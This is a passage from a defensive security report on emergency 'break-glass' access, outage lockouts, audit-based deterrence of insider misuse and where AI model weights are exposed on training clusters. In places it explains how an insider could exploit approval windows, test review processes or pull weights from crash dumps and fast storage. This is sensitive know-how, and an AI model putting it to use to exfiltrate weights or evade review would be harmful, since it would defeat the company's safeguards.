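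Data Center Dynamics reported that Facebook employees could not get into their offices or use the company's security login. Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, put the outage at almost six hours, and Data Center Dynamics put it at seven. Janardhan still defended the security measures, arguing that better daily protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. An AI company guarding model weights has even more reason to accept that tradeoff.

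*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), the Google book that includes the chapter by Barrett and colleagues, opens with a smaller and odder lockout. Google employees kept shared secrets in an internal password manager, including the WiFi password for the company's commuter buses. On 27 September 2012, the transport team emailed thousands of people that this password had changed. So many of them looked it up that the main copy of the service stopped responding. The backup took over the traffic and promptly failed too. The engineer on call had never dealt with such a failure, because the service had run for five years without one.

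Restarting the service required a smart card, which Google kept in safes at several offices. A colleague in Australia could not open the safe there because the combination was in the password manager. Another in California had memorised the combination to a different safe and took out a card, but the service still would not start. The Australians then drilled their safe open, which took an hour, but their cards produced the same error. After another hour, the team realised that the green light on the card reader did not mean the card was in correctly. They turned the card over and the service restarted.

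Of the two mistakes, only the safe combination involved a circular dependency. A copy of the combination in a sealed envelope would have solved that problem, but the team would still have put the card in the wrong way round. A yearly rehearsal would probably have exposed both mistakes.

The most recent case involves Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors. According to Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the first failure began at 11:20 UTC, and a change in a database's permissions caused it, not an attack. The change led to a faulty file for bot-detection software, and Cloudflare's systems sent the file to its whole network within seconds. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the network had serious trouble delivering traffic for about two hours and ten minutes.

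On 5 December, while Cloudflare was responding to a vulnerability in the web framework React, another configuration change broke 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11 UTC and traffic recovered a minute later, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (2025).

Cloudflare admits that both repairs took too long, partly because its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed and partly because some internal tools were down. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Global Outage Traced to Internal Database Change* (2025) reports that the November failure locked the team out of its internal dashboard. Customers couldn't log in to their dashboard either, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which was also down. Only customers who already had an open session or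 an access token could still make changes.

Cloudflare had already had some warning in June 2025, when a storage failure took down several of the products that it both sells and uses to secure its internal systems. One of them was Access, which controls who can reach a company's internal applications. The outage lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes, according to *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025).

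Cloudflare finished its review in spring 2026. Before the review, only a handful of people could use its break-glass routes, which reached few tools. Engineers listed the tools they would need in an outage and built backup authorisation for 18 important services, along with emergency scripts and proxies. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 people took part in a drill. These changes should shorten the next outage, but they also increase the number of people whose dishonesty or stolen credentials could do damage. In its account, Cloudflare does not mention whether a second person must approve the use of a backup route, which matters more for security than the number of services covered.

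All three accounts come from the companies concerned. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, notes that independent accounts of outages may never appear in the United States, where the federal Cyber Safety Review Board has not met since the government dismissed its members in January 2025. Facebook and Cloudflare both acknowledge that security slowed their repairs, but neither says by how many minutes.

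### Routes that survive an outage

In *Design for Recovery*, another chapter of the Google book, Joyner, McCune and colleagues advise against issuing emergency credentials through single sign-on, which gives employees one login for everything. They make an exception for a simplified replacement with few dependencies. The backup can be less convenient than the normal system, but its access rules should be just as strict.

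They also warn about credentials that expire. Short lifetimes are good practice because a stolen credential soon stops working, but an outage may last longer than the credential. Suppose a company issues each engineer a 24-hour credential once a day. If a six-hour outage starts at a random time, there is a one-in-four chance that a given engineer's credential will expire before it ends. If everybody renews at the same hour, the whole team loses access together. To rule this out, the company needs

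```
L ≥ R + D
```

where *L* is the lifetime of a credential, *R* the time between renewals and *D* the longest outage the company plans for. With daily renewal and a six-hour outage, the credential must last at least 30 hours. A thief might then have six more hours to use it, which seems a reasonable price. Planning for a week-long outage would cost much more, because every credential would have to last eight days.

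Responders also need a way to talk to each other, because the usual chat service may be down or an attacker may be reading it. Joyner and colleagues suggest choosing a channel with as few dependencies as possible, and note that even telephone conference lines increasingly run over the internet. Google places self-contained sets of critical services on racks in different parts of the world. If a global failure cuts the regions off from each other, engineers can repair the racks they can still reach and work outwards from there.

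Barrett and colleagues recommend "panic rooms" for failures of the authorisation system, with the break-glass route working only from those rooms. Google's ordinary security gives nobody extra access for being on the office network, so the fallback returns to the older practice of trusting people by location, and adds physical controls to compensate. Millikin, in *By any other CNAME*, describes how Google staff once used such a room. A new employee with the initials LDAP asked for a workstation with that name. Many machines used the same short name to find the company's directory service, so they began contacting the new workstation instead, and nearly everything broke. Someone took a laptop into the locked room, which had a direct connection to the production network, and followed a procedure staff had practised in disaster drills.

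Practice matters because people may fail to use an emergency tool even when it works. Joyner and colleagues recommend setting a maximum time between exercises and keeping emergency procedures close to everyday ones, so that tired engineers can rely on habit. Google, for example, built an emergency mode into extensions for the browser its staff already use. Facebook had rehearsed large failures before 2021, which helped it restore services, but it had never simulated losing its entire backbone.

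A drill can also test whether anyone notices the emergency access. In one exercise, Google had its reliability engineers use break-glass credentials while the standard access-control services were down. The security team confirmed that the right alert went off and that the request was legitimate. This is a better test than checking only whether the credentials work, since an insider could misuse an emergency route that doesn't trigger an alert.

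### Emergency accounts in the cloud

A company that rents its computers from a cloud provider can't build a panic room in the provider's data centre, but it can keep an emergency account. Google Cloud advises customers to create emergency users with "super admin" rights, enough to repair any misconfiguration of their cloud systems. These users don't belong to any particular employee, so they survive when people leave or change jobs, and they log in without the customer's single sign-on. Each of these choices removes a dependency but also a protection. For example, nobody will notice strange activity on an account without an owner the way they would on their own.

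Microsoft similarly advises companies that use Entra ID, its cloud sign-in service, to have at least two emergency accounts. They should be created directly in Entra so that they still work if the company's own identity system fails. These accounts permanently hold the most powerful role, Global Administrator. The company should keep their credentials offline, in fireproof safes at separate locations. It should also exempt at least one of the accounts from its conditional access policies (sign-in rules such as "only from a company laptop"), because a mistake in one of these can lock out every administrator.

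AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests that customers keep a dedicated account with a few users who can sign in without the usual identity provider. In an emergency, these users sign in with a password and a second factor, then take on a role that administrators have already set up in the production accounts.

Microsoft used to advise leaving at least one emergency account out of phone-based multi-factor sign-in, which requires a code or a tap on a phone in addition to the password. If the mobile network or the service that sends the codes failed, no one could sign in to the accounts that needed them. But in October 2024 Microsoft began to require multi-factor sign-in for its main administration sites, with no exception for emergency accounts. Its reason was that a second factor blocks more than 99% of attempts to take over accounts. Emergency accounts are especially attractive to attackers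 because they permanently control everything.

Hardware keys resolve most of the old objection. A hardware key is a small device that proves its identity cryptographically when someone plugs it in, without a phone signal or text message. It can still break or go missing, which is a good reason to have two accounts with separate keys in separate safes.

Microsoft also tells customers to set an alert for every sign-in to an emergency account and to test the accounts at least every 90 days and after relevant staff changes. Nobody uses these accounts for ordinary work, so a sign-in outside a drill should mean either a real emergency or misuse. The alert must reach people by a route that doesn't depend on the failed systems, or it will arrive after the emergency is over.

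Even a well-maintained emergency account depends on the provider. If Microsoft's sign-in service goes down, a customer can't sign in to the account, even with the key from its safe. Joyner and colleagues accept that a company may sometimes have to wait for someone else to repair a layer it doesn't control.

### Should permanent emergency accounts exist?

*The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025) argues that emergency accounts with standing access add to the security risk. Companies defend them as necessary in a crisis, but anyone who steals the login gets immediate control. The paper proposes break-glass accounts that have no permissions of their own and can only request them. Several authorised people approve the request, software grants the permissions for a short period and then removes them, and the security team gets an immediate alert. Two of the three writers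 work for AlienGiraffe AI and the third advises it, and the paper promotes their own architecture for granting temporary access to data. They therefore have a reason to present standing access as the main cause of breaches.

The argument for keeping an emergency account with permanent rights is that the software that grants temporary access can be down too. A request for temporary access needs a working network, a service that identifies the requester, a way to reach the approvers and a program that turns their approval into permissions. The emergency account needs fewer of these.

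The table tests both positions against the three cases. The answers are inferences from the companies' accounts, since none of them ran the experiment.

| Outage | Temporary access on request | Permanent emergency account |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | Would have failed from a distance, because both networks were down | Would also have failed from a distance, but might have worked for someone standing at the equipment |
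| Google password manager, 2012 | Would have failed if the request system kept any secret in the password manager | Existed in effect, as smart cards in safes, and failed until the team opened a safe and turned a card over |
| Cloudflare, late 2025 | Doubtful, because security systems were blocking staff from their tools | Would probably have helped if it reached the right tools, but the existing routes reached few |

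The outages are evidence against relying entirely on just-in-time access. They only modestly support keeping permanent emergency accounts, because a powerful password would not have solved either company's problem. Facebook's problem was the network, and Google's was a locked safe and an unpractised team.

Google's current arrangement combines the two. According to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (2024), nobody may enter its most security-critical systems alone, even in an emergency. These systems include the services that identify users. An engineer must ask another authorised person for access and, for sufficiently sensitive services, cite an emergency in progress. Access usually lasts less than a day, and a security team checks every grant for these systems. For most work, engineers send commands through a "safe proxy", a program that runs only permitted commands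 and requires a second person's approval for risky ones.

The one exception is for lockouts. Google keeps special keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and they let one person open a command line on a production machine without approval. These keys are a permanent emergency credential of the kind that Bistolfi and colleagues oppose, although they are narrower and better guarded than an administrator password that works every day. The system logs the whole session, but Barrett and colleagues warn that a skilled insider can easily get round many tools for recording command-line sessions, and that even a complete transcript may be hard to follow.

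A company could give up less than Google does, because two people can approve something without a network. One person can hold the hardware key and another its PIN, or each can hold half of a password, which Microsoft has also suggested. This would keep a second person involved during a shared outage, which, as the earlier calculation showed, adding online approvers cannot overcome. The two people would have to meet or at least speak by telephone, which would be too slow for some failures, though Facebook's engineers had to travel to the data centres anyway.

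The offline credential also needs much less power than a super admin has, because it only has to restart the sign-in and approval systems. Once those are running, the engineer can request further access in the normal way, with a colleague's agreement. A credential limited to this would let its holder repair the approval system without reading customer data. The limit is hard to achieve, because anyone who controls a sign-in service may be able to create an account that can read everything. Any change made with the credential therefore needs to trigger an alert that its holder can't switch off.

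Better tools can reduce the number of emergencies that need break-glass access. Glean's *Service restoration access* describes a process for when normal administrative routes are unavailable. Administrators approve certain commands in advance, an engineer submits one, a colleague reviews it, and an isolated service runs it with limited permissions. This should work well for failures that somebody foresaw, but Beekley (2022), in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, cautions that automation can't cover every case, especially during an incident. In 2019 conference slides published by USENIX, Google engineers estimated that their programme to replace direct human changes with controlled tools could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages they considered.

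Automatic approval is a riskier shortcut. Google Cloud lets customers set up software, including AI agents, to approve temporary access after checking for a matching support ticket. Engineers then don't have to wait for an approver who is asleep, but an engineer who can write the ticket can get in without anyone else's agreement. The engineer also can't get in this way if the ticket system is down.

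### Misuse by staff and intruders

In 2010 Google dismissed a site reliability engineer for breaking its internal privacy rules. Gawker, which broke the story, reported that the engineer had looked into the accounts of teenagers the engineer knew, including call records and chat contacts, and that a complaint from outside the company exposed this. Site reliability engineers needed broad permissions to keep services running, so the engineer already had the access and did not have to fake an emergency or use a break-glass procedure. Barrett and colleagues now advise companies always to guard against one person being able to access user data alone. Under such a rule, the engineer would at least have had to explain each request to a colleague.

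An intrusion at Microsoft that began in late 2023 also relied on ordinary standing access. Russian state hackers tried common passwords on many accounts until they got into an old test account that had no multi-factor sign-in. According to Bistolfi and colleagues, this account had access to an application with elevated permissions. The hackers used those permissions to create their own malicious applications and read Microsoft staff's email.

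The account was left over from testing, by Bistolfi and colleagues' own description, and nothing suggests that Microsoft kept it for emergencies. They nevertheless treat the case as proof that emergency accounts contribute to the incidents they are meant to solve. They also describe the account's power inconsistently, calling it "low-privilege" in one passage and blaming the privileges it had built up in another. The case is strong evidence for closing forgotten accounts and requiring a second factor everywhere, but it applies to emergency accounts only by analogy. An emergency account protected by a password alone would have been open to the same attack and would have given the hackers full control at once.

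Google Cloud acknowledges that highly privileged employees pose a greater insider risk while their permissions are temporarily elevated. An intruder who has taken over an engineer's laptop can also exploit temporary access by waiting until a colleague approves a genuine request, then using the session alongside the engineer. A short time limit reduces this opportunity but does not remove it.

As in the hospital snooping cases, the Google engineer and Microsoft's intruders used ordinary access. These cases are only weak evidence that emergency routes are safe, because companies rarely publish cases of internal misuse. But before an AI company puts much effort into the two hardware keys in its safes, it should search for old test accounts, automated programs and engineers' everyday roles that can already reach its checkpoints.

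## Can review after the event deter misuse?

The Google engineer and the intruders at Microsoft never had to use break-glass access. Anyone who does use it leaves a record, and most of the schemes described so far rely on someone reviewing that record later. The review can't undo the access, and it can discourage misuse only if people expect the reviewer to recognise it and the penalty to outweigh what they gain.

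### From log entry to verdict

My Health Record, Australia's national system of health summaries, lets patients lock their records with a code. In an emergency, a clinic or pharmacy can override the code for five days. Guidance from the country's privacy regulator on what should happen after an override (OAIC, 2024) covers most of what a review needs.

The software logs who opened the record, when, and what they looked at. It cannot detect what caused the emergency or why nobody could get the patient's consent, so the provider should also keep a register of these. The reviewer compares the log with the register, and can start with any override that appears only in the log.

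A long log can still omit a fact the reviewer needs. In *Log Design for Accountability*, Butin, Chicote and Le Métayer give the example of a bank that must send a customer two letters by different dates, one about a new card and one containing its PIN. The log shows that the bank posted a letter but not which one, so an auditor can't tell whether the bank missed a deadline. They propose numbering each duty and recording that number with the action that fulfils it. Similarly, recording an incident number with an engineer's override would show the reviewer which incident prompted it.

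Butin and colleagues also warn against logging everything, because a fuller log exposes more personal data if it leaks, but they accept that investigators of an unforeseen attack may need as much information as possible. A company guarding weights should lean towards the fuller log, since its reviewer is looking for theft as well as broken rules.

Someone must review the access alerts, and for England's Summary Care Record, a national system, that person is a privacy officer. When a clinician has claimed to be treating a patient, the officer checks the attendance records for that patient, according to NHS Digital's *Information governance for SCR*. Each organisation decides how many alerts to review, and NHS Digital's *SCR governance person training* gives checking 50% of alerts and checking weekly as examples. According to Vision, a supplier of medical software, the alert viewer also prevents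 people from closing alerts they caused.

The reviewer needs a test for whether access was justified. In Australia, the provider must have reasonably believed that access was necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, and that getting the patient's consent was unreasonable or impracticable. Consent is not needed if the threat is to public health. Working in an emergency department does not by itself justify using the override, nor does a patient forgetting their code, and staff may not use it to check whether a record contains anything restricted. These exclusions help a reviewer more than the general test because they settle common cases quickly.

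OAIC asks for regular reviews but does not set a deadline for them. A fixed deadline would be better because the override lasts five days. A reviewer who checks on the first day can still cut improper access short, but by the end of the month the access will have expired.

A review can end in three ways. If the override was justified, the reviewer closes the case. If the user acted honestly but there was no emergency, the organisation should change a rule or retrain staff. If there is no good explanation, the organisation should investigate. In Australia, the organisation must also report unauthorised use to the system's operator and, where relevant, the regulator, even if it was a mistake. Civil or criminal penalties may follow.

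The same procedure would work on a cluster. Suppose Lena bypasses an approval requirement at 3 a.m. to restart a storage server. By noon, a colleague from another team compares her commands with the monitoring data, sees that the server failed at 2:40, and closes the case. If the log shows that Lena also opened a model checkpoint, the colleague instead asks her why the restart required it, and tells the security team the same day if her answer is unconvincing.

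### Proving authority afterwards

Some researchers have proposed moving nearly the whole permission check to after the event, an approach called a-posteriori access control. *Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems*, by Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle, describes a version in which the system checks who users are but mostly lets them act without first checking whether a policy allows it. Users keep secure logs of the permissions and events they may later need as evidence. If an auditor questions an action, the user must prove from those logs that it was allowed.

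In their example, the hospital's policy lets doctors read their own patients' medical data. Dr. David logs receiving the policy as entry A2 and logs that Alice has become a patient as entry A4. When the privacy officer later asks why David opened Alice's record, David submits this proof:

```
[A2, A4] >> david mayRead(david, alice)
```

The symbol >> means that the entries on the left prove the statement on the right. Finding a proof can be hard, so users have a program to help them. Checking a proof is much easier, and the auditor's program is short enough for a person to verify by hand.

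In the emergency case, Alice arrives ill while David is off duty. Dr. Diana reads and updates Alice's record and tells a nurse, Natalie, to give Alice a medicine. Neither Diana nor Natalie has the required authority yet. Half an hour later, Alice feels better and accepts Diana as her doctor. At the end of the shift, Diana formally authorises Natalie, so both can now justify what they did.

Late authorisation would suit an outage because staff could keep working while the authorisation service was down, although sign-in and logging would still have to work. But if Alice had remained unconscious, Diana would have had no consent to log, and a person would have had to judge the case, as Butin and colleagues expect for most break-glass situations. Late authorisation also gives an insider time to find an accomplice. For example, an engineer who copied a checkpoint at night could ask a corrupt manager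 to approve it in the morning. An organisation that allows late authorisation should therefore limit which actions people can authorise late, and how late.

*Did You Break the Glass Properly?*, a 2025 conference paper by Al Amin, Shah and colleagues, describes a system that does more of the checking before access. When a doctor requests a record in an emergency, a senior colleague must agree that the emergency is real. Both sign the request with private cryptographic keys, so neither can later deny it. The system checks the patient's wishes, notifies the patient's emergency contact and records the access. Reviewers then decide whether the access complied with policy. The requester, the approver, the unit that keeps the logs and the reviewer must all be different.

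Each log entry has seven fields: the entry number, the patient, the record opened, the requester, the approver, the place of access and the time. None gives the reason for access. A reviewer could tell that a doctor opened the record in an ambulance with a senior's approval, but would have to look elsewhere to learn what was wrong with the patient.

Several auditors vote on each access, choosing compliant, non-compliant or not determined. If too few auditors vote, the result is "not determined", which requires further investigation. Otherwise the most common answer becomes the result. With seven auditors, three votes for compliant, two for non-compliant and two for not determined would clear the doctor, although four of the seven had not found the access compliant. An AI company would do better to investigate any override that even one reviewer thought improper.

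The system stores its records on blockchains, which are shared ledgers designed to be very hard to change later. Al Amin and colleagues measured the system's cost and speed, but not whether its verdicts were correct. Over 100 days, a doubly signed request cost an average of $6.69 on the Ethereum network and $0.03 on a cheaper one, and the reviewing software handled about 48 log entries a second. A blockchain can protect a record from changes whether or not the record is true, and a separate log server that engineers can't alter would provide much of the same protection more simply.

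The compulsory approval also means that this system would not have helped the engineer at 3 a.m. whose approver didn't answer the phone.

### What happens in practice

An organisation can have a review procedure and not follow it. OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* reports a survey of 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies. The regulator chose them because the national operator's logs showed that each had used emergency access in 2022. Yet 65% of respondents said their organisation had not used it that year.

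Only 28% said they recorded each use, and nearly all of those records appeared incomplete. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs, and more than half of those that did had no review schedule. Of the 89 respondents with a written policy on recording emergency access, almost half kept no such records. The regulator could discover this only because the operator had its own logs, which is a practical reason to alert someone outside the team using an override.

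When someone does respond to misuse, the effect can be large. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial that ran from January to July 2018 at a large academic medical centre. It included 444 employees whom the centre's monitoring system had flagged for opening patients' records without permission. On the night they were flagged, 219 of them received an email saying that the hospital had identified the access and that it was a privacy violation. The other 225 received nothing.

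| | Warned by email | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |

The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended, so the warned employees stopped without seeing a colleague punished. They had probably assumed that nobody was watching until they received the email. They may also have expected a later penalty, which did come.

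The difference between the groups is too large to be explained by chance, but the trial has limits. It took place at one hospital and concerned ordinary snooping, not overrides. Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring, and so had an interest in a good result. The paper calls the trial "nonrandomized" but also describes choosing at random which employees got the email. Its description of the statistics mentions hospitals' Medicaid costs, apparently in text left over from another study. The count might also have missed employees who switched to a colleague's login after the warning.

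Nearly all the repeat accesses involved a patient whose record the employee had already opened. The trial therefore shows mainly that a prompt warning stops people from reopening the same patient's record. It can't show whether the prospect of a warning would have prevented the first access, because all 444 employees had already made theirs.

### How large must the penalty be?

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that deterring crime depends on both the chance of detection and the size of the punishment. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, apply this idea to organisations that audit their own staff. A simple version needs three quantities. Let *G* be what a person gains from misusing an override, *p* the chance that a reviewer finds and proves the misuse, and *S* the penalty. If the person keeps the gain even when caught, their expected result is:

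```
p(G − S) + (1 − p)G = G − pS
```

Misuse doesn't pay when this is negative, which means when *pS* > *G*.

Suppose a company has 500 overrides a year, reviews a random 10% of them, and its reviewers recognise half of the misuse they see. Then *p* is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the penalty must exceed 20 times the gain. A second company has five overrides a year, reviews all of them, and recognises 80% of the misuse, so *p* is 0.8 and the penalty need only exceed 1.25 times the gain.

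| Overrides a year | Number reviewed | Misuse recognised | *p* | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 50% | 0.05 | 20*G* |
| 500 | 500 | 50% | 0.5 | 2*G* |
| 5 | 5 | 80% | 0.8 | 1.25*G* |

If the gain from misuse is worth a month's salary, the first company must threaten a loss of more than 20 months' pay to deter it. The other company, which has few overrides, needs to threaten only a little over five weeks' pay, and its reviewers do a tenth of the reading. This assumes that they recognise misuse at a higher rate, which is reasonable because a reviewer with five cases can phone each user and check each explanation. An organisation that wants reviews to deter misuse should first reduce the number of overrides by moving routine work to ordinary permissions.

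The Australian figures imply a weak deterrent. If fewer than 13% of organisations read their logs, the average *p* from their own reviews is below 0.13 even if reviewers catch every misuse in the logs they read, so the penalty must be nearly eight times the gain to deter misuse. The national operator also monitors emergency access, which raises *p* by an unknown amount.

Repeated misuse is easier to deter than a single act. If each misuse carries an independent 5% chance of discovery, someone who does it 14 times has about an even chance of getting caught. If the accesses were improper, the user in Porto who typed the same reason 124 times would almost certainly have been caught at that rate. In practice the chances aren't independent, since a reviewer who accepts a reason once will probably accept it again.

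Deterrence depends more on what staff believe *p* to be than on its true value. An organisation can review every override and deter nobody if staff don't know that it does. Publishing the number of reviews and their results, without names, would be an easy remedy.

Heavy penalties have drawbacks, even if raising *S* seems to take fewer resources than raising *p*. Blocki and colleagues include one in their model because a fearful workplace may be less productive. With emergency access, fear could also stop an honest doctor or engineer from breaking the glass when they should.

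### Deciding what to audit

An auditor who can't read everything has to choose what to inspect, and a clever insider will try to predict the choice. An audit game models this mathematically. In the version by Blocki and colleagues, the auditor can inspect one of several targets, such as accesses to different records. The auditor announces the probability of inspecting each target and the size of the punishment. Knowing both, the insider attacks whichever target offers them the best expected result.

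Under the model's assumptions, an insider could work out the policy by watching, even if it were not announced. It is therefore safer to use a policy that deters even people who know about it than one that depends on secrecy.

Suppose a company has two kinds of override, and misusing one is worth 2 to a dishonest engineer while misusing the other is worth 6. The penalty for being caught is 10, and the auditor can check only one of the two. If the auditor checks each with probability 0.5, the engineer expects 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 from misusing the first and 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 from misusing the second, and so misuses the second. If the auditor instead checks the first with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.7, which takes no extra work, the engineer expects −1 from misusing either and does better to leave both alone.

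With many targets and an adjustable penalty, the best policy is hard to calculate because the insider's expected loss is the product of two quantities that the auditor chooses together. Blocki and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in a practical amount of time and gets as close to the best policy as the auditor wants. They assume the gains and losses are known, but an organisation would have to estimate them.

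Other researchers have applied this reasoning to break-glass access. Blocki and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Zhao and Johnson in which employees can override a rule at their discretion but face an audit. *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (Zhao and Johnson, 2010) proposes letting staff in large firms extend their own access, with audits and incentives that give them reason to use it well.

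### Warning before the access

Warnings can deter more people without increasing the number of audits. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents a scheme for hospital systems that raise far more alerts than anyone can investigate. When a request looks suspicious, the system sometimes shows a message such as "Your access may be investigated. Would you like to proceed?" Audits take place at the end of the day, and people who proceeded after seeing the warning are more likely to be audited.

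Their figures for an employee who opens the record of a patient with the same surname show how it works. An expert helped them set the scale of the gains and losses. The snoop gains 400 if nobody audits the access and loses 2,000 if somebody does. Suppose the hospital can audit 10% of such alerts. Without warnings, the snoop expects to come out ahead:

```
0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 160
```

Now suppose the system shows the warning for a random 60% of these alerts and spends all its audits on them. One in six warned accesses then gets an audit, and a snoop who sees the warning expects:

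```
5/6 × 400 − 1/6 × 2,000 = 0
```

The model assumes that people give up if they expect to gain nothing. The same 10% audit rate now stops 60% of the snoops, up from none. The other 40% see no warning and are not audited.

Users could get around this by cancelling whenever the warning appears and trying again until it doesn't, so Yan and colleagues reserve a small part of the audit budget for people who make repeated requests. In the hospital's data, 18.6% of warned users quit, and nearly all alerts were false alarms, so most of the people who quit were probably innocent. Yan and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that quitting reveals a person as an attacker.

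The researchers tested the scheme on records of about 10.75 million accesses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, covering 56 working days in 2017. The hospital's rules would have raised about 460 alerts a day, for reasons such as a shared address or a patient who worked in the same department. The researchers assumed auditors could check 30, 50 or 70 of these a day. Compared with the same audit method without warnings, the scheme improved the auditor's expected score by 16%, 47% and 77% respectively. These figures use the smallest of three penalties to the score for scaring off an honest user. With a penalty ten times as large and more of the audits reserved for repeated requests, the improvement with 30 audits fell to about 3%.

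The evaluation used real accesses but a hypothetical attacker. The score combines estimated gains and losses, so a 77% improvement does not mean 77% less snooping. The model also assumes a single attacker who calculates perfectly. In *Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games*, Chen, Hu and Jiang (2022) object that a defender rarely knows so much about an attacker. Their alternative limits an attacker's average gain under any strategy, but it depends on the attacker coming back many times, and they tested it only in simulations.

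Rationing warnings and audits makes sense when there are 460 alerts a day, but a company with five overrides a year can warn every user and review every case.

### A theft that happens once

The condition *pS* > *G* is much harder to meet for model weights. None of the work described in this section covers them, so what follows applies its reasoning to a new case.

The gain from stealing model weights may be very large. Suppose a buyer offers an engineer $10 million for one copy. Even if *p* is 0.8, the punishment must be as bad for the engineer as losing more than $12.5 million to deter the theft. For most people, dismissal is a far smaller loss than that. A long prison sentence might be enough, but only if the police can arrest the engineer.

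Let *h* be the chance that someone can impose the penalty. The condition becomes *phS* > *G*. If reviewers recognise 80% of thefts but only one thief in 20 can be brought to court, *ph* is 0.04 and the penalty must exceed 25 times the gain. For an intruder working from abroad with an engineer's stolen password, *h* may be close to zero, in which case no realistic penalty would be large enough. A careless review might also punish the engineer instead of the intruder.

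The researchers who proposed a-posteriori control recognised this kind of limit. Dekker and colleagues require some assurance that users will not "vanish" after an illegal act, such as an employment contract or a sum held as bail. They also concede that their method lacks the strong guarantees that military systems need. Etalle and Winsborough (2007), in *A posteriori compliance control*, would give data only to people who use auditable systems and are "subject to penalty". They present deterrence as a complement to prevention. An intruder using an employed engineer's account does not meet their condition, though the engineer probably does.

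The other difficulty is that copying a model's weights once may do all the damage. In the email trial, the hospital could tolerate 444 first offences because the warnings prevented hundreds of later ones. Someone who has copied a complete set of weights doesn't need to come back. Deterrence also has to work on everyone. If it fails on one person in 100, an AI company may already have lost its model, whereas a hospital would have one snoop left to catch.

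Deterrence is still worth having, because most people with access to a cluster don't work for a foreign government. An engineer tempted to take a checkpoint to a new employer has a career to lose, and the police could find them, so a near-certain review the next morning would probably deter them. But a company can't tell in advance which insiders a review would deter, so copying weights should still require a second person's approval.

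A review can also limit the damage from a theft it failed to prevent. A company that learns of the theft within a day can close the route the intruder used and change the stolen password before the intruder takes a newer model. It can also warn the government and prepare for misuse of the stolen model. If the company limits how fast data can leave the cluster, an immediate alert may let someone stop the transfer before it finishes.

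Some thieves will test the review process before they try to steal anything. An insider might use an override to open a harmless file near the model checkpoints and see whether anyone asks about it. If a reviewer does ask, the insider may decide that the real attempt is too risky, or the security team may have a reason to look more closely before it happens.

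## When does repairing a training cluster require access to model weights?

Whether overrides on a training cluster are rare enough to review carefully depends on how often machines break and how many repairs require access to the weights. Large clusters break several times a day. Repairs rarely require a person to look at the weights, but the permissions engineers use to make them often let the engineers read the weights anyway.

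### Where weights are during training

A large model does not fit on one GPU, the type of chip that does most of the computing in AI training, so training software splits the weights into pieces called shards and spreads them over many GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains models on groups of thousands of GPUs, with a full copy of the model in each group. One of the models had 2 trillion weights, which would take up 4 terabytes at two bytes each. If a group had 4,000 GPUs, a server with eight of them would hold about 8 gigabytes, so an intruder who got into it would have 0.2% of the model.

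A checkpoint brings the shards together. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 GPUs that had 523 checkpoint events in 55 days, more than nine a day. When a run restarted, the servers together read from shared storage at about 150 gigabytes a second on average, fast enough to load 4 terabytes in under half a minute. Fast storage shortens outages, but it also means that a model's size does little to slow a thief already inside the cluster, so the company has to limit the connections leading out.

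Some companies keep checkpoints in many more places. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that can save a checkpoint after every training step. It stores checkpoints in the servers' main memory and on their local disks, with backup copies on other servers, so a restart doesn't depend on remote storage. Access rules that cover only the central checkpoint folder would not apply to these copies.

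Weights also cross the network whenever a server saves or loads a checkpoint. At Meta, GPUs rejoining a run fetch their shards directly from other GPUs. Ordinary training traffic consists largely of gradients, the adjustments the GPUs calculate at each step. Gradients are not weights, but someone with an old checkpoint and a record of every later adjustment could in principle work out the current model.

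The least obvious copies of the weights are in crash dumps, the files a failing program leaves behind for engineers to debug. According to *CUDA Core Dump* (2025), a guide from vLLM, a project that makes software for running language models, a GPU dump includes the GPU's entire memory by default. For a large model, this can come to hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers can change the settings to leave the memory out. NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* also documents settings that let a user trigger a dump on demand and choose where the file goes. A company should leave GPU memory out of dumps on its training clusters unless someone gets approval to include it, because an engineer under pressure is unlikely to check the settings.

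### Why administrator rights usually include the weights

On an ordinary server, an administrator can read the memory of any running program, attach a debugger to it, or replace the software that checks file permissions. They can also start a program under the training job's account, which must be able to read checkpoints for training to work. Removing the administrator's permission to open the checkpoint folder therefore achieves little if they can still use that account.

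*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the same exposure for models in use. Unless the hardware encrypts the weights, anyone who controls the operating system or has physical access to the machine can read them in the server's memory and on the connections between chips.

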